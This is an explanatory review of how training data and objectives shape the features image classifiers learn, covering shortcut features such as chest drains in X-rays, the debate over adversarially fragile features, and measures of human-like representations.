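# How training data and objectives shape the features that neural networks learn

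## What features are, and what makes one attackable or a proxy

During training, an algorithm adjusts an artificial neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network's answers to a set of examples are mostly right. People don't specify which properties of a photograph or a sentence the network should compute along the way. The properties it computes are its features, and they often differ from the ones a person would name. A feature is attackable if it predicts the right answer but flips when the input changes by an amount too small for people to notice. Researchers call a feature a proxy, or shortcut, when it only stands in for what people meant by the label.

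*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes an attackable feature built by hand. Goh broke down the truck and frog images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny colour photographs, into patterns ranging from coarse to fine. Each fine pattern correlates only weakly with the label. He added up the fragile ones, giving each the sign that favours the correct label, and got a single feature that helps separate trucks from frogs. But natural photographs vary very little along those patterns, so a change that is tiny relative to the whole image is large relative to that variation, and it can change which class the feature indicates.

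The best-known proxy is the chest drain, a plastic tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no drain. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure hid poor performance on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

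*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a gap in the same direction but about half as wide, 0.85 against 0.77, for a classifier trained on a different collection of X-rays. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues measured only 0.840 against 0.812 for MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and medical text. The MedCLIP figures are hard to interpret because three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but showed one. A gap between groups of patients is also only suggestive, since patients with drains may differ in other ways. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends the stricter test of changing the suspected cue while holding the clinical content fixed, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

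A drain is visible, and no imperceptible change to the pixels can remove it from the image. It is a proxy because it shows treatment, while the label was supposed to mean disease. People cannot see Goh's feature, but it can predict the label correctly on every natural photograph of a truck or a frog and fail only when somebody tampers with the image. A feature can also be both a proxy and attackable, for instance if the network's own drain detector is easy to fool. Proxies can be invisible too. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans partly through signs of sex and race that people cannot see.

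### Functions and directions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number, scaled so that its mean is zero and its variance is one over the dataset. For example, a feature could measure how furry an image is. A classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and chooses a label based on the sign of the total. In a deep network, these features are the activations of the second-to-last layer.

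Researchers who study the inside of networks tend to start from those activations. For a given input, a layer produces a vector z of d numbers, which is the network's representation of that input. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) read a concept from z with a linear probe, ⟨z, v⟩ + b, where the feature is the direction v and the probe measures how far z lies along it.

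Any such direction also defines a function of the input, computed by running the network and projecting its activations onto that direction. Either definition works for asking whether a feature is attackable. The choice matters when asking how features share a layer, because directions can overlap and a layer may have too few non-overlapping ones for all its features. Work on superposition (storing more features than a layer has dimensions) starts from this problem.

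A representation can contain information that the model doesn't use. For example, Fel and colleagues note that a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites a real example involving UNI, a model for microscope slides. A classifier could identify the source hospital from UNI's representations with an AUC of 0.948. After an added projection suppressed that information, the AUC fell to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The representations therefore contained information about the hospital that was barely needed for diagnosis.

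### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions of Ilyas and colleagues cover the case of two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. Write E for the average over the data. A feature f is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

which says that f tends to be positive when the label is positive and negative when it is negative. Now let an attacker add to each input a change δ from some allowed set. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for γ above zero, if

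E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

that is, if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change to every input. A useful non-robust feature passes the first test with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ, even γ = 0. Both tests are relative. Usefulness depends on the dataset, robustness on what the attacker may do, and a feature that is robust against one kind of change can be fragile against another.

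Goh showed that for a linear feature, the second quantity is exactly the usefulness minus ε · s, where ε is the size of the allowed change and s is the feature's sensitivity to the worst direction of change. Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.6, and ε = 0.05. The feature with s = 2 keeps 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while the one with s = 20 drops to 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 and points to the wrong label.

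Goh also found a gap in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though only the robust part predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that their experiments exclude such mixtures even though their definition does not.

This scheme does not distinguish proxies from other features. Usefulness compares a feature with the labels in the dataset, and the formula has no term for what the labelers intended, so a chest drain counts as highly useful. Identifying a proxy requires a second dataset in which the cue has been removed or reversed, or no longer correlates with the label. A proxy is then a feature whose usefulness drops sharply from the first dataset to the second.

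### How attacks work, and what training optimises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the model's answer changes. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use both to attack networks and to train them. The attacker first fixes a budget, commonly that no pixel may move by more than ε. The gradient of the loss L, the network's error on this input, then shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it makes the error worse. The attacker shifts every pixel by a small step α in the harmful direction, pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats:

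x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

where Π is the pulling back. (A single step of the full size ε is the older fast gradient sign method.) A search of this sort climbs only locally and could miss something worse. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses bunched tightly together. They conclude that attacks using gradients will rarely do much better, though isolated worse points may exist.

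The training objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. Classification raises log p(y | x), the log-probability that the network gives to the correct label y for the input x. Contrastive learning uses no labels. It pulls together the representations of two altered versions of one image, such as a crop and a recoloured copy, and pushes away those of other images. Some models do the same with images and their captions. Masked prediction hides part of the input, such as a patch or a word, and penalises errors in filling it in. Generative modelling raises log p(x), the log-probability of the input itself. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that log p(x) and log p(y | x) add up to the log-probability of image and label together, so one network can train on any mixture of the two. Ordinary classification does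 not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because it rewards features only for how well they predict the label. Adversarial training keeps the labels but replaces each training input with the highest-loss version that the attacker can find within the budget, and minimises E[ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ].

### How researchers measure likeness to human features

Here, a representation is human-aligned when its similarities, cues or errors match those of people. The term does not refer to a model's goals. Researchers measure this alignment in several ways, and a model can improve on one measure without improving on another. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work showing that networks trained on more data make somewhat more human-like errors but do not necessarily fit brain recordings better.

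Their own measure is the odd-one-out task, in which people look at three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. For a network, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between each pair of representations, take the closest pair, and count the remaining picture as the network's choice. The pictures come from THINGS, a set of 1,854 everyday object categories. A later release for THINGS, described in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), contains 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people. Random guessing matches the human choice a third of the time, and the best possible score is only about 67%, because people disagree over triplets like knife, table and candelabra. A low score need not mean that the network lacks the right features, since Muttenthaler and colleagues raised scores substantially just by applying a linear transformation,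 which reweights features the network already has. Because the photographs are ordinary ones, a high score doesn't show whether the features behind it would survive an attack.

Shape bias is measured on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the images that a model labels as either the shape or the texture, it is the share labeled as the shape. People score about 96%, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). This is probably the most quoted of the measures and also the least reliable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, observe that a model with 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20% right. With all their usual labels available, the convolutional networks they tested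 named the shape in just 4% of these images and the texture in 21%, so the ratio was based on only about a quarter of the images.

The "texture" in the test images also carries colour and bits of outline, as *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out. People in the original experiment answered by choosing among silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape, so the human score of 96% may be somewhat too high. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that blanking out the background texture raised the score of an unchanged network about as much as retraining on restyled images did. Even a perfect version of the test would show only which cue wins when two disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) stresses that this differs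 from how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue.

Error consistency asks whether a model and a person fail on the same images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it, with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Take two observers who are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images; if they in fact agree on 80%, κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. That is close to what people reach with one another, which Chang Ortega and colleagues put at about 0.39. Much of the human data comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), with 85,120 trials across 90 participants.

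The measure, κ, records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it treats calling a dog a cat the same as calling it a truck. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that κ cannot be high when one observer is much more accurate than the other, and that it is zero whenever exactly one of them is perfect. It is also noisy. In their simulations, the confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. Their reanalysis still finds the gap between people and machines, but it fails to confirm many of the published differences between models.

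Other measures are based on where in an image the evidence lies. For the ClickMe dataset, people clicked on the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. Chang Ortega and colleagues correlate maps of these clicks with attribution maps, which estimate how much each region contributed to a network's answer, and divide the correlation by the agreement between people. The maps show where the evidence is but not which property was used, so a network that used the texture of a dog's face would match well with a person who used its shape. The result also depends on how faithful the attribution method is.

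Researchers also compare a model's features with brain recordings. The usual procedure, described in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), is to show the same images to a model and to people in a scanner (or monkeys with electrodes), then fit a regularised linear regression from the model's features to each recorded response. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out images, corrected for noise in the recordings. The regression can ignore model features that have no counterpart in the brain, so a model with many such features can still score well. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) therefore also runs the regression from neurons to model units, and combines the two results by their harmonic mean. A model that explains 50% of the variance in one direction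 and 10% in the other would score about 17%.

### Four accounts of where such features come from

On the data account, attackable features are real regularities in the dataset, and a network learns them because they predict the label. On the fitting-error account, they are accidents of learning from limited or mislabelled examples and do not hold in general. On the packing account, they result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so a small change to many of them can also affect one that matters. On the objective account, the training objective determines which of the available features the network learns.

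The best response to attackable features depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. If the features are real regularities, filtering them out of the data or penalising their use should work, but would probably reduce accuracy because the network gives up correct information. If they are errors of fitting, cleaner labels and better-behaved training should remove the weakness without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. If they result from crowding, editing the data is less promising unless it reduces how many features the network has to store, and adding dimensions might help more. If they depend on the objective, training on the same images for a different task should produce different features.

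The training data partly explain why the network used the chest drain, because the tube correlates with the diagnosis. We still don't know why the network relied on the tube when the lung was also visible in the image. For attackable features, even the basic cause is disputed, and more than one explanation may be correct. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the data are the cause, but allow that adversarial examples can arise in other ways.

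## The case that attackable features come from the data

Ilyas and colleagues argue that training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Much of the earlier work treated adversarial examples as flaws caused by overfitting or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If the vulnerability comes from the data instead, even a network without such flaws would be easy to attack, because it would have correctly learned patterns that are real but fragile.

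### How weak cues can beat a strong one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task that shows how this could happen. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong cue equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak cues, say 10,000, each an independent random number with mean 0.03 · y and variance 1. A single weak cue has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03 · y and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the average because it is right more often than the strong cue.

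Suppose an attacker shifts every weak cue by 0.06 against the label. Each shift is small next to the cue's natural spread of 1, but the expected value of their average moves to −0.03 · y, and the average's sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The same shift moves the strong cue from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

More training data would not help here. If an attacker flips the weak cues of an input whose strong cue is right, the result looks just like a clean input from the other class whose strong cue is wrong. No classifier can get both right, and the attacked case is 19 times as common (95% against 5%). Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the highest possible accuracy under attack by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% under this attack, and one with 99% at most 19%. They also prove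 that, for a linear classifier and slightly stronger weak cues, adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong cue and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

The trade-off is a property of this task and does not necessarily hold for others. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training still finds an accurate but fragile one because nothing in its objective favors robustness.

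### Rebuilding a dataset from a robust model's features

To test whether real photographs contain such signals, Ilyas and colleagues tried to separate the robust features of a dataset from the non-robust ones. They used CIFAR-10 and "restricted ImageNet", a subset of the ImageNet photo collection sorted into nine classes such as dog, bird and insect.

Their first experiment started with an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, the researchers picked a second image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the network's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to x. They gave the resulting image x's label. It should contain the features that the robust network uses to recognise x. Any other features come from the random image, so they should not predict the label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images with standard training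 and tested it on the original test set.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The attack budget is the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
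| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control in the last row rules out the rebuilding procedure as the cause. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that this result refutes any claim that a standard ingredient of training, such as stochastic gradient descent, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the dataset.

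However, training on the rebuilt images achieves only part of what adversarial training does. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel. With a limit of 3/255, a network trained on the rebuilt images got 42.2% right, compared with 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%.

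To find the reason, they checked whether an attack on one network also shifted the answers of four others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If it did, they counted the attack as changing a feature of the data. Otherwise, they counted it as exploiting a quirk of that one network. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 changed features of the data, so the network had still learned fragile features from the supposedly robust dataset. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made up of fragile ones, so a network trained in the ordinary way can learn the fragile parts alone. If they are right, it may be impossible to filter attackable features out of a dataset completely, because the features a network learns also depend on how it processes the images.

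### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In the second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class for each training image and used projected gradient descent to change the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network from scratch on this dataset and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

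| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for restricted ImageNet is less clear. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories grouped into its nine classes, so always answering "dog" might score far higher than one in nine.

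Overfitting in the original network can't easily explain these scores. If that network had relied on a pattern that just happened to predict the label in its own training images, the attack would have inserted that pattern, and a new network that learned it would have done no better than chance on fresh images. But the new networks did better than chance on unaltered photographs. They also scored 55% (random classes) and 44% (fixed classes) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set.

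With random wrong classes, the visible content of an image doesn't help predict its new label, because a picture of a dog is equally likely to carry any label. With fixed wrong classes, the researchers shifted every label to the next class, so that every dog was labelled "frog", for example. A visible dog then predicts the label "frog" very well in training, and a network that learns this association will misclassify clean images of dogs. The fixed version is therefore the harder test, because robust features lead the network to wrong answers on clean images and only fragile features can help it.

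The network trained on fixed classes could have learned either association, so Ilyas and colleagues measured both. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, the network gave the true label for 43.7% and the shifted label for 16.2%, so it relied more on the fragile signal than on the visible object. When they made the altered images with a robust network instead of an ordinary one, the newly trained network gave the true label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%. Small changes that attack a robust network evidently don't carry enough of the fragile signal to outweigh the visible object.

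Other groups have reproduced the result, but with smaller effects for fixed classes. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% accuracy with random classes and 33.4% with fixed ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 46.8% and 21.9%. All of these beat guessing. The harder fixed-class test therefore supports the existence of useful non-robust features, but its results vary too much to establish how much accuracy those features can provide.

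Eric Wallace, who commented on the original paper, suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one through knowledge encoded in the altered images. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it can't be copying weights, since the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They said it may well be copying features, but that this is what their own hypothesis proposes. If the old network's fragile features did not generalise, a network that copied them would fail on clean images too.

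### Robust cues can leak into the altered images

A more specific worry about the random version is that a new network could learn from faint traces of robust features, without using any fragile ones. If a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by at most 0.1, attacking a dog towards "cat" raises the feature from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog. But across a whole dataset with random labels, images labelled "cat" score slightly higher on average than images labelled "dog", and the network could learn to recognise cats from that difference.

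Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features alone could contribute on CIFAR-10. He took the ten features of a robust linear model, whose robustness he could calculate exactly, and trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only those features. With random target classes, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the clean test set. With fixed target classes, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance.

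Goh describes the contribution of his robust features as at least 23.5 points out of 88. However, the 88 appears to be the score for restricted ImageNet, and the comparable CIFAR-10 score is 63.3%. Random guessing would score 10%, so his robust features account for about 13 of the 53 points gained over chance, or roughly a quarter. This is a lower bound, because a more complex set might explain more.

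In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the concern and said it was one reason they had created the fixed version. In that version, the robust features predict the wrong label, and a small attack can't reverse them. Goh agreed that the fixed results were more reliable and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of that accuracy. Robust features therefore account for part of the headline figure of 63.3%, and the results for fixed classes are better evidence, though they are smaller and less consistent.

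### Robust and non-robust features overlap

None of this shows what the fragile patterns are. They could be artefacts unrelated to the object, such as traces of image processing, or small parts of things that people recognise. Springer and colleagues give the example of a dog's nose, whose fine texture helps to predict "dog" but, unlike the shape of the whole dog, is easy to alter.

To test whether fragile and robust features are related, they combined the two experiments. They trained networks on the altered, relabelled images, where only fragile features would be useful, and tested them on images rebuilt from robust networks, where only robust features would be useful. If the two sets of features were unrelated, a network trained with random classes should score at chance on these images, and one trained with fixed classes should score below chance. On CIFAR-10, the random version scored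 21% to 23% and the fixed version 11% to 14%, against a chance level of 10%. On nine ImageNet classes, the fixed version scored 22% to 24%, against a chance level of 11%.

The CIFAR-10 margin for fixed classes is small. The test also assumes that the rebuilt images contain only robust features, and later work by Crawford and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. If fragile features survive in the rebuilt images, they could produce the same scores without any overlap. Still, both studies suggest that many attackable features are fragments of recognisable ones. If so, they would be less alien than the noise-like patterns in adversarial examples suggest, and harder to remove without damaging something useful.

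### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training images. Shared features learned from similar data would explain this better than random defects in each network. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, any two accurate classifiers rely on the same weak cues, so shifting those cues fools both.

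Ilyas and colleagues looked for this pattern in real networks. They made the fixed-class dataset with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Shared features would produce this result, but five architectures are few, and those that resemble a ResNet-50 may simply score higher on both measures. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples designed not to transfer between networks, and new networks learned almost nothing from them, which fits the same trend.

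The features that networks share most may not be the most fragile ones. Springer and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to design attacks meant to make other networks give a particular wrong answer, but these attacks rarely worked. They worked far more often when the researchers first made the ResNet-50 slightly robust, using adversarial training with a perturbation budget of about 1/16. Similarly, an ordinary network recognised 79.9% of test images rebuilt from a slightly robust network's features, but only 58.3% of those rebuilt from another ordinary network's. Shared features in the data still explain transfer well, but ordinary networks also seem to learn fragile features that differ from one network to the next.

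### Tests from 2026

Crawford and colleagues estimated how many adversarial examples depend on features of the data by comparing the attacked network with four others. They scored each attack by how far it moved the other networks' answers, where 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1, which suggests that they exploited quirks of that network. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, so the data account fits strong attacks well but the weakest ones poorly. The measure probably favours the data account somewhat, because the comparison networks share an architecture and a training method, and a defect that this method always produces would look like a feature of the data.

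The account has also held up outside everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-class experiment on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained only on altered images scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing scores 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing scores 50%. The researchers didn't run the fixed version, so leaked robust features may explain part of these scores.

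Mouton and colleagues also measured how giving up these features affects accuracy. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%. But when they blurred the test images, added noise or otherwise degraded them, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained network's to 45.8%. On degraded retinal scans, the figures were 27.7% and 60.9%. Adversarial training did not help on the pneumonia X-rays. They note that they trained none of the networks on degraded images; doing so might have narrowed the gap. Their results fit the idea that fragile features are useful mainly when new images closely resemble the training images.

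Non-robust features don't always help, even on ordinary test images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on these images. Such features can still meet the definition of useful, which only requires that a feature predict the label on average.

After these tests, the central claim still holds in a limited form. Useful non-robust features exist, and networks trained for accuracy rely on them. Engstrom and colleagues add that the dataset may not be the only cause, since some architectures might be unable to learn these features. Other researchers have since asked whether the features are useful at all outside supervised classification.

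### A mismatch between two measures of distance

If the fragile patterns really predict the label, calling them errors depends on a human standard of which changes are small. Ilyas and colleagues make this precise for a task where vulnerability can be calculated exactly. The two classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix, which records how far the data spread in each direction. A classifier fitted by maximum likelihood measures distance relative to that spread, so a step of a given length counts for more in a direction where the data barely vary, whereas the attacker measures the same step by its ordinary length.

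In their theorem, the attacker tries to raise the classifier's loss but pays a penalty for the length of the change, and a constant C sets the price. The attack then raises the loss by

[ sum over i of (1 + 1/(C · σᵢ − 1))² ] − d

where d is the number of dimensions and the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, meaning the variances along its main axes. Take C = 1 and two dimensions. If both variances are 10, each term is (10/9)², or about 1.23, and the excess loss is 0.47. If the variances are 18 and 2, the total spread is unchanged, but the terms are (18/17)² ≈ 1.12 and 2² = 4, and the excess is 3.12. Nearly all of it comes from the narrow direction, where a change that is short for the attacker is long relative to the data. For a fixed total variance, the excess is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions, so that the two measures agree. (The proof drops constant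 factors, so the comparison means more than the individual figures.)

A second theorem describes what robust training does in this task. It leaves the learned centre μ alone but replaces each variance σ with

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4)

where λ falls as the attack budget grows. With λ = 10, for instance, the variance of 2 becomes about 2.2 and the variance of 18 about 18.2. The classifier's weight on a direction is inversely proportional to the variance it has learned, so the weight falls by about 9% in the narrow direction and 1% in the wide one. The robust classifier deliberately misjudges the data, and does so most where the data's measure of distance differs most from the attacker's.

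Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as imposing a prior, an assumption about which features to use that does not come from the data. They conclude that robust and interpretable models will need human priors built into their training. Tidying up an ordinary network's explanation after training is not enough to make the network interpretable, because an explanation that shows only recognisable patterns will hide others that the network uses but that mean nothing to people.

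Such a prior is hard to write down. The usual form of adversarial training encodes one fact about human vision, that very small pixel changes don't alter what an object is. People also ignore rotations, shifts and smooth distortions. Tsipras and colleagues note that which changes to allow depends on the task, and Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that small pixel changes are a tiny part of what a model should learn to ignore.

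## The case that they come from errors in fitting the data

A network can be easy to attack even when its training data contain no fragile signal. It may have memorised wrong labels, seen too few examples, or learned a fragile way of separating the classes when a sturdier one existed.

### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that exploit the flaws of a single network. He trained a ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 as the target, and ten more ResNet18s from different random starting weights. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may add things that really are typical of planes, such as a bluer background. To avoid this, he searched for a change that lowers two losses at once:

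L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

Here f is the target network and the fᵢ are the other ten. The first term pushes the target towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten on the right one. He then tried the attacks on newly trained networks that had not been used in the search.

He also repeated the fixed-class relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with both kinds of attack. The last two columns show how a network trained on the altered images labelled clean test images.

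| Limit on the change | Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Overall size | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Overall size | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attacks fooled the target about as often as ordinary ones but almost never worked on another network. A new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true labels. It learned to give dogs the label of the next class, as a person would from those images.

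The retraining result is a little weaker than it looks because the second term of his loss rewards any change that makes the ten other networks more confident in the true class. The altered dog images may therefore contain extra evidence of "dog", which would strengthen the link between dogs and the shifted label and could hide a weak, fragile signal for the target class. The transfer figures show more directly that the attacks exploit something specific to one network.

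Nakkiran allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Crawford and colleagues found that, at this limit, almost no successful ordinary attacks exploited quirks of one network. The two results are compatible because exploitable quirks exist around nearly every image, but an attacker who simply follows the gradient usually changes shared features as well.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's second demonstration uses data he built to have no fragile signal. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all white (every pixel +1) or all black (every pixel −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. The task is to tell white from black, but 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that adds up the pixels and checks the sign gets the colour right even if an attacker moves every pixel by almost 0.9, because every pixel starts at least 0.9 from zero.

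He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

His explanation is that the network first learns the correct boundary between black and white, then has to bend it to fit the wrong labels. Two white squares, one labelled "white" and the other "black", differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel. A network that fits both labels must change its answer somewhere between them, so the boundary passes within 0.1 of at least one of them, and the output has to change much more steeply than the colours alone require. Without the pixel noise, no network could fit both labels, because the mislabelled squares would be exact copies of correctly labelled ones.

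Nakkiran offers this as an intuition, and it explains only part of the result. It accounts for a weakness at about 0.1 near some of the images, but the trained network failed at 0.01 nearly everywhere.

Researchers also dispute what "no fragile signal" means. Nakkiran avoids Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features because he considers it vacuous. He argues that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the natural data, so every dataset contains non-robust features by that definition. He means instead that the geometry of the black and white images has no vulnerable direction. Engstrom and colleagues see the same images as more evidence that the dataset matters, since ordinary networks trained on them stay robust as long as there is no label noise or overfitting.

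### How gradient descent can choose a fragile network

A network can be fragile even without wrong labels in its training data. Many settings of its weights can fit the same training set perfectly, and gradient descent tends to reach particular ones, which researchers call its implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

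They studied networks with two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU function). The second layer adds up these outputs with positive or negative weights. Earlier theory had established that once such a network gets every training example right, further training by very small steps moves it towards a candidate solution of this problem:

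minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ is the list of all weights and constants and N(x) is the network's output. Roughly, training looks for the smallest weights that still classify every example with some room to spare. For a linear classifier that would also give the most robust boundary.

A version of their example with 10,000 dimensions shows why it can fail for a network. Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs, half labelled +1 and half −1. Each input has the value 100 in its own coordinate and zero elsewhere. Both networks below have one neuron per input, and each neuron's second-layer weight equals its input's label.

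- Network A gives each neuron a weight of 0.02 on its own coordinate and a constant of −1. Its own input produces 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1, and any other input leaves it at −1, well short of firing.
- Network B uses a weight of 0.01 and no constant. Its own input again produces 1, but any other input leaves it at exactly 0, on the verge of firing.

Both networks classify every example correctly with an output of +1 or −1, and B does it with smaller weights. An attacker needs a change of length 50 to flip A, but can flip B on a positive example with a change of length 2.83. The attacker adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples. The neuron for each of those coordinates then contributes −0.0004, and together these contributions take the output from +1 to −1.

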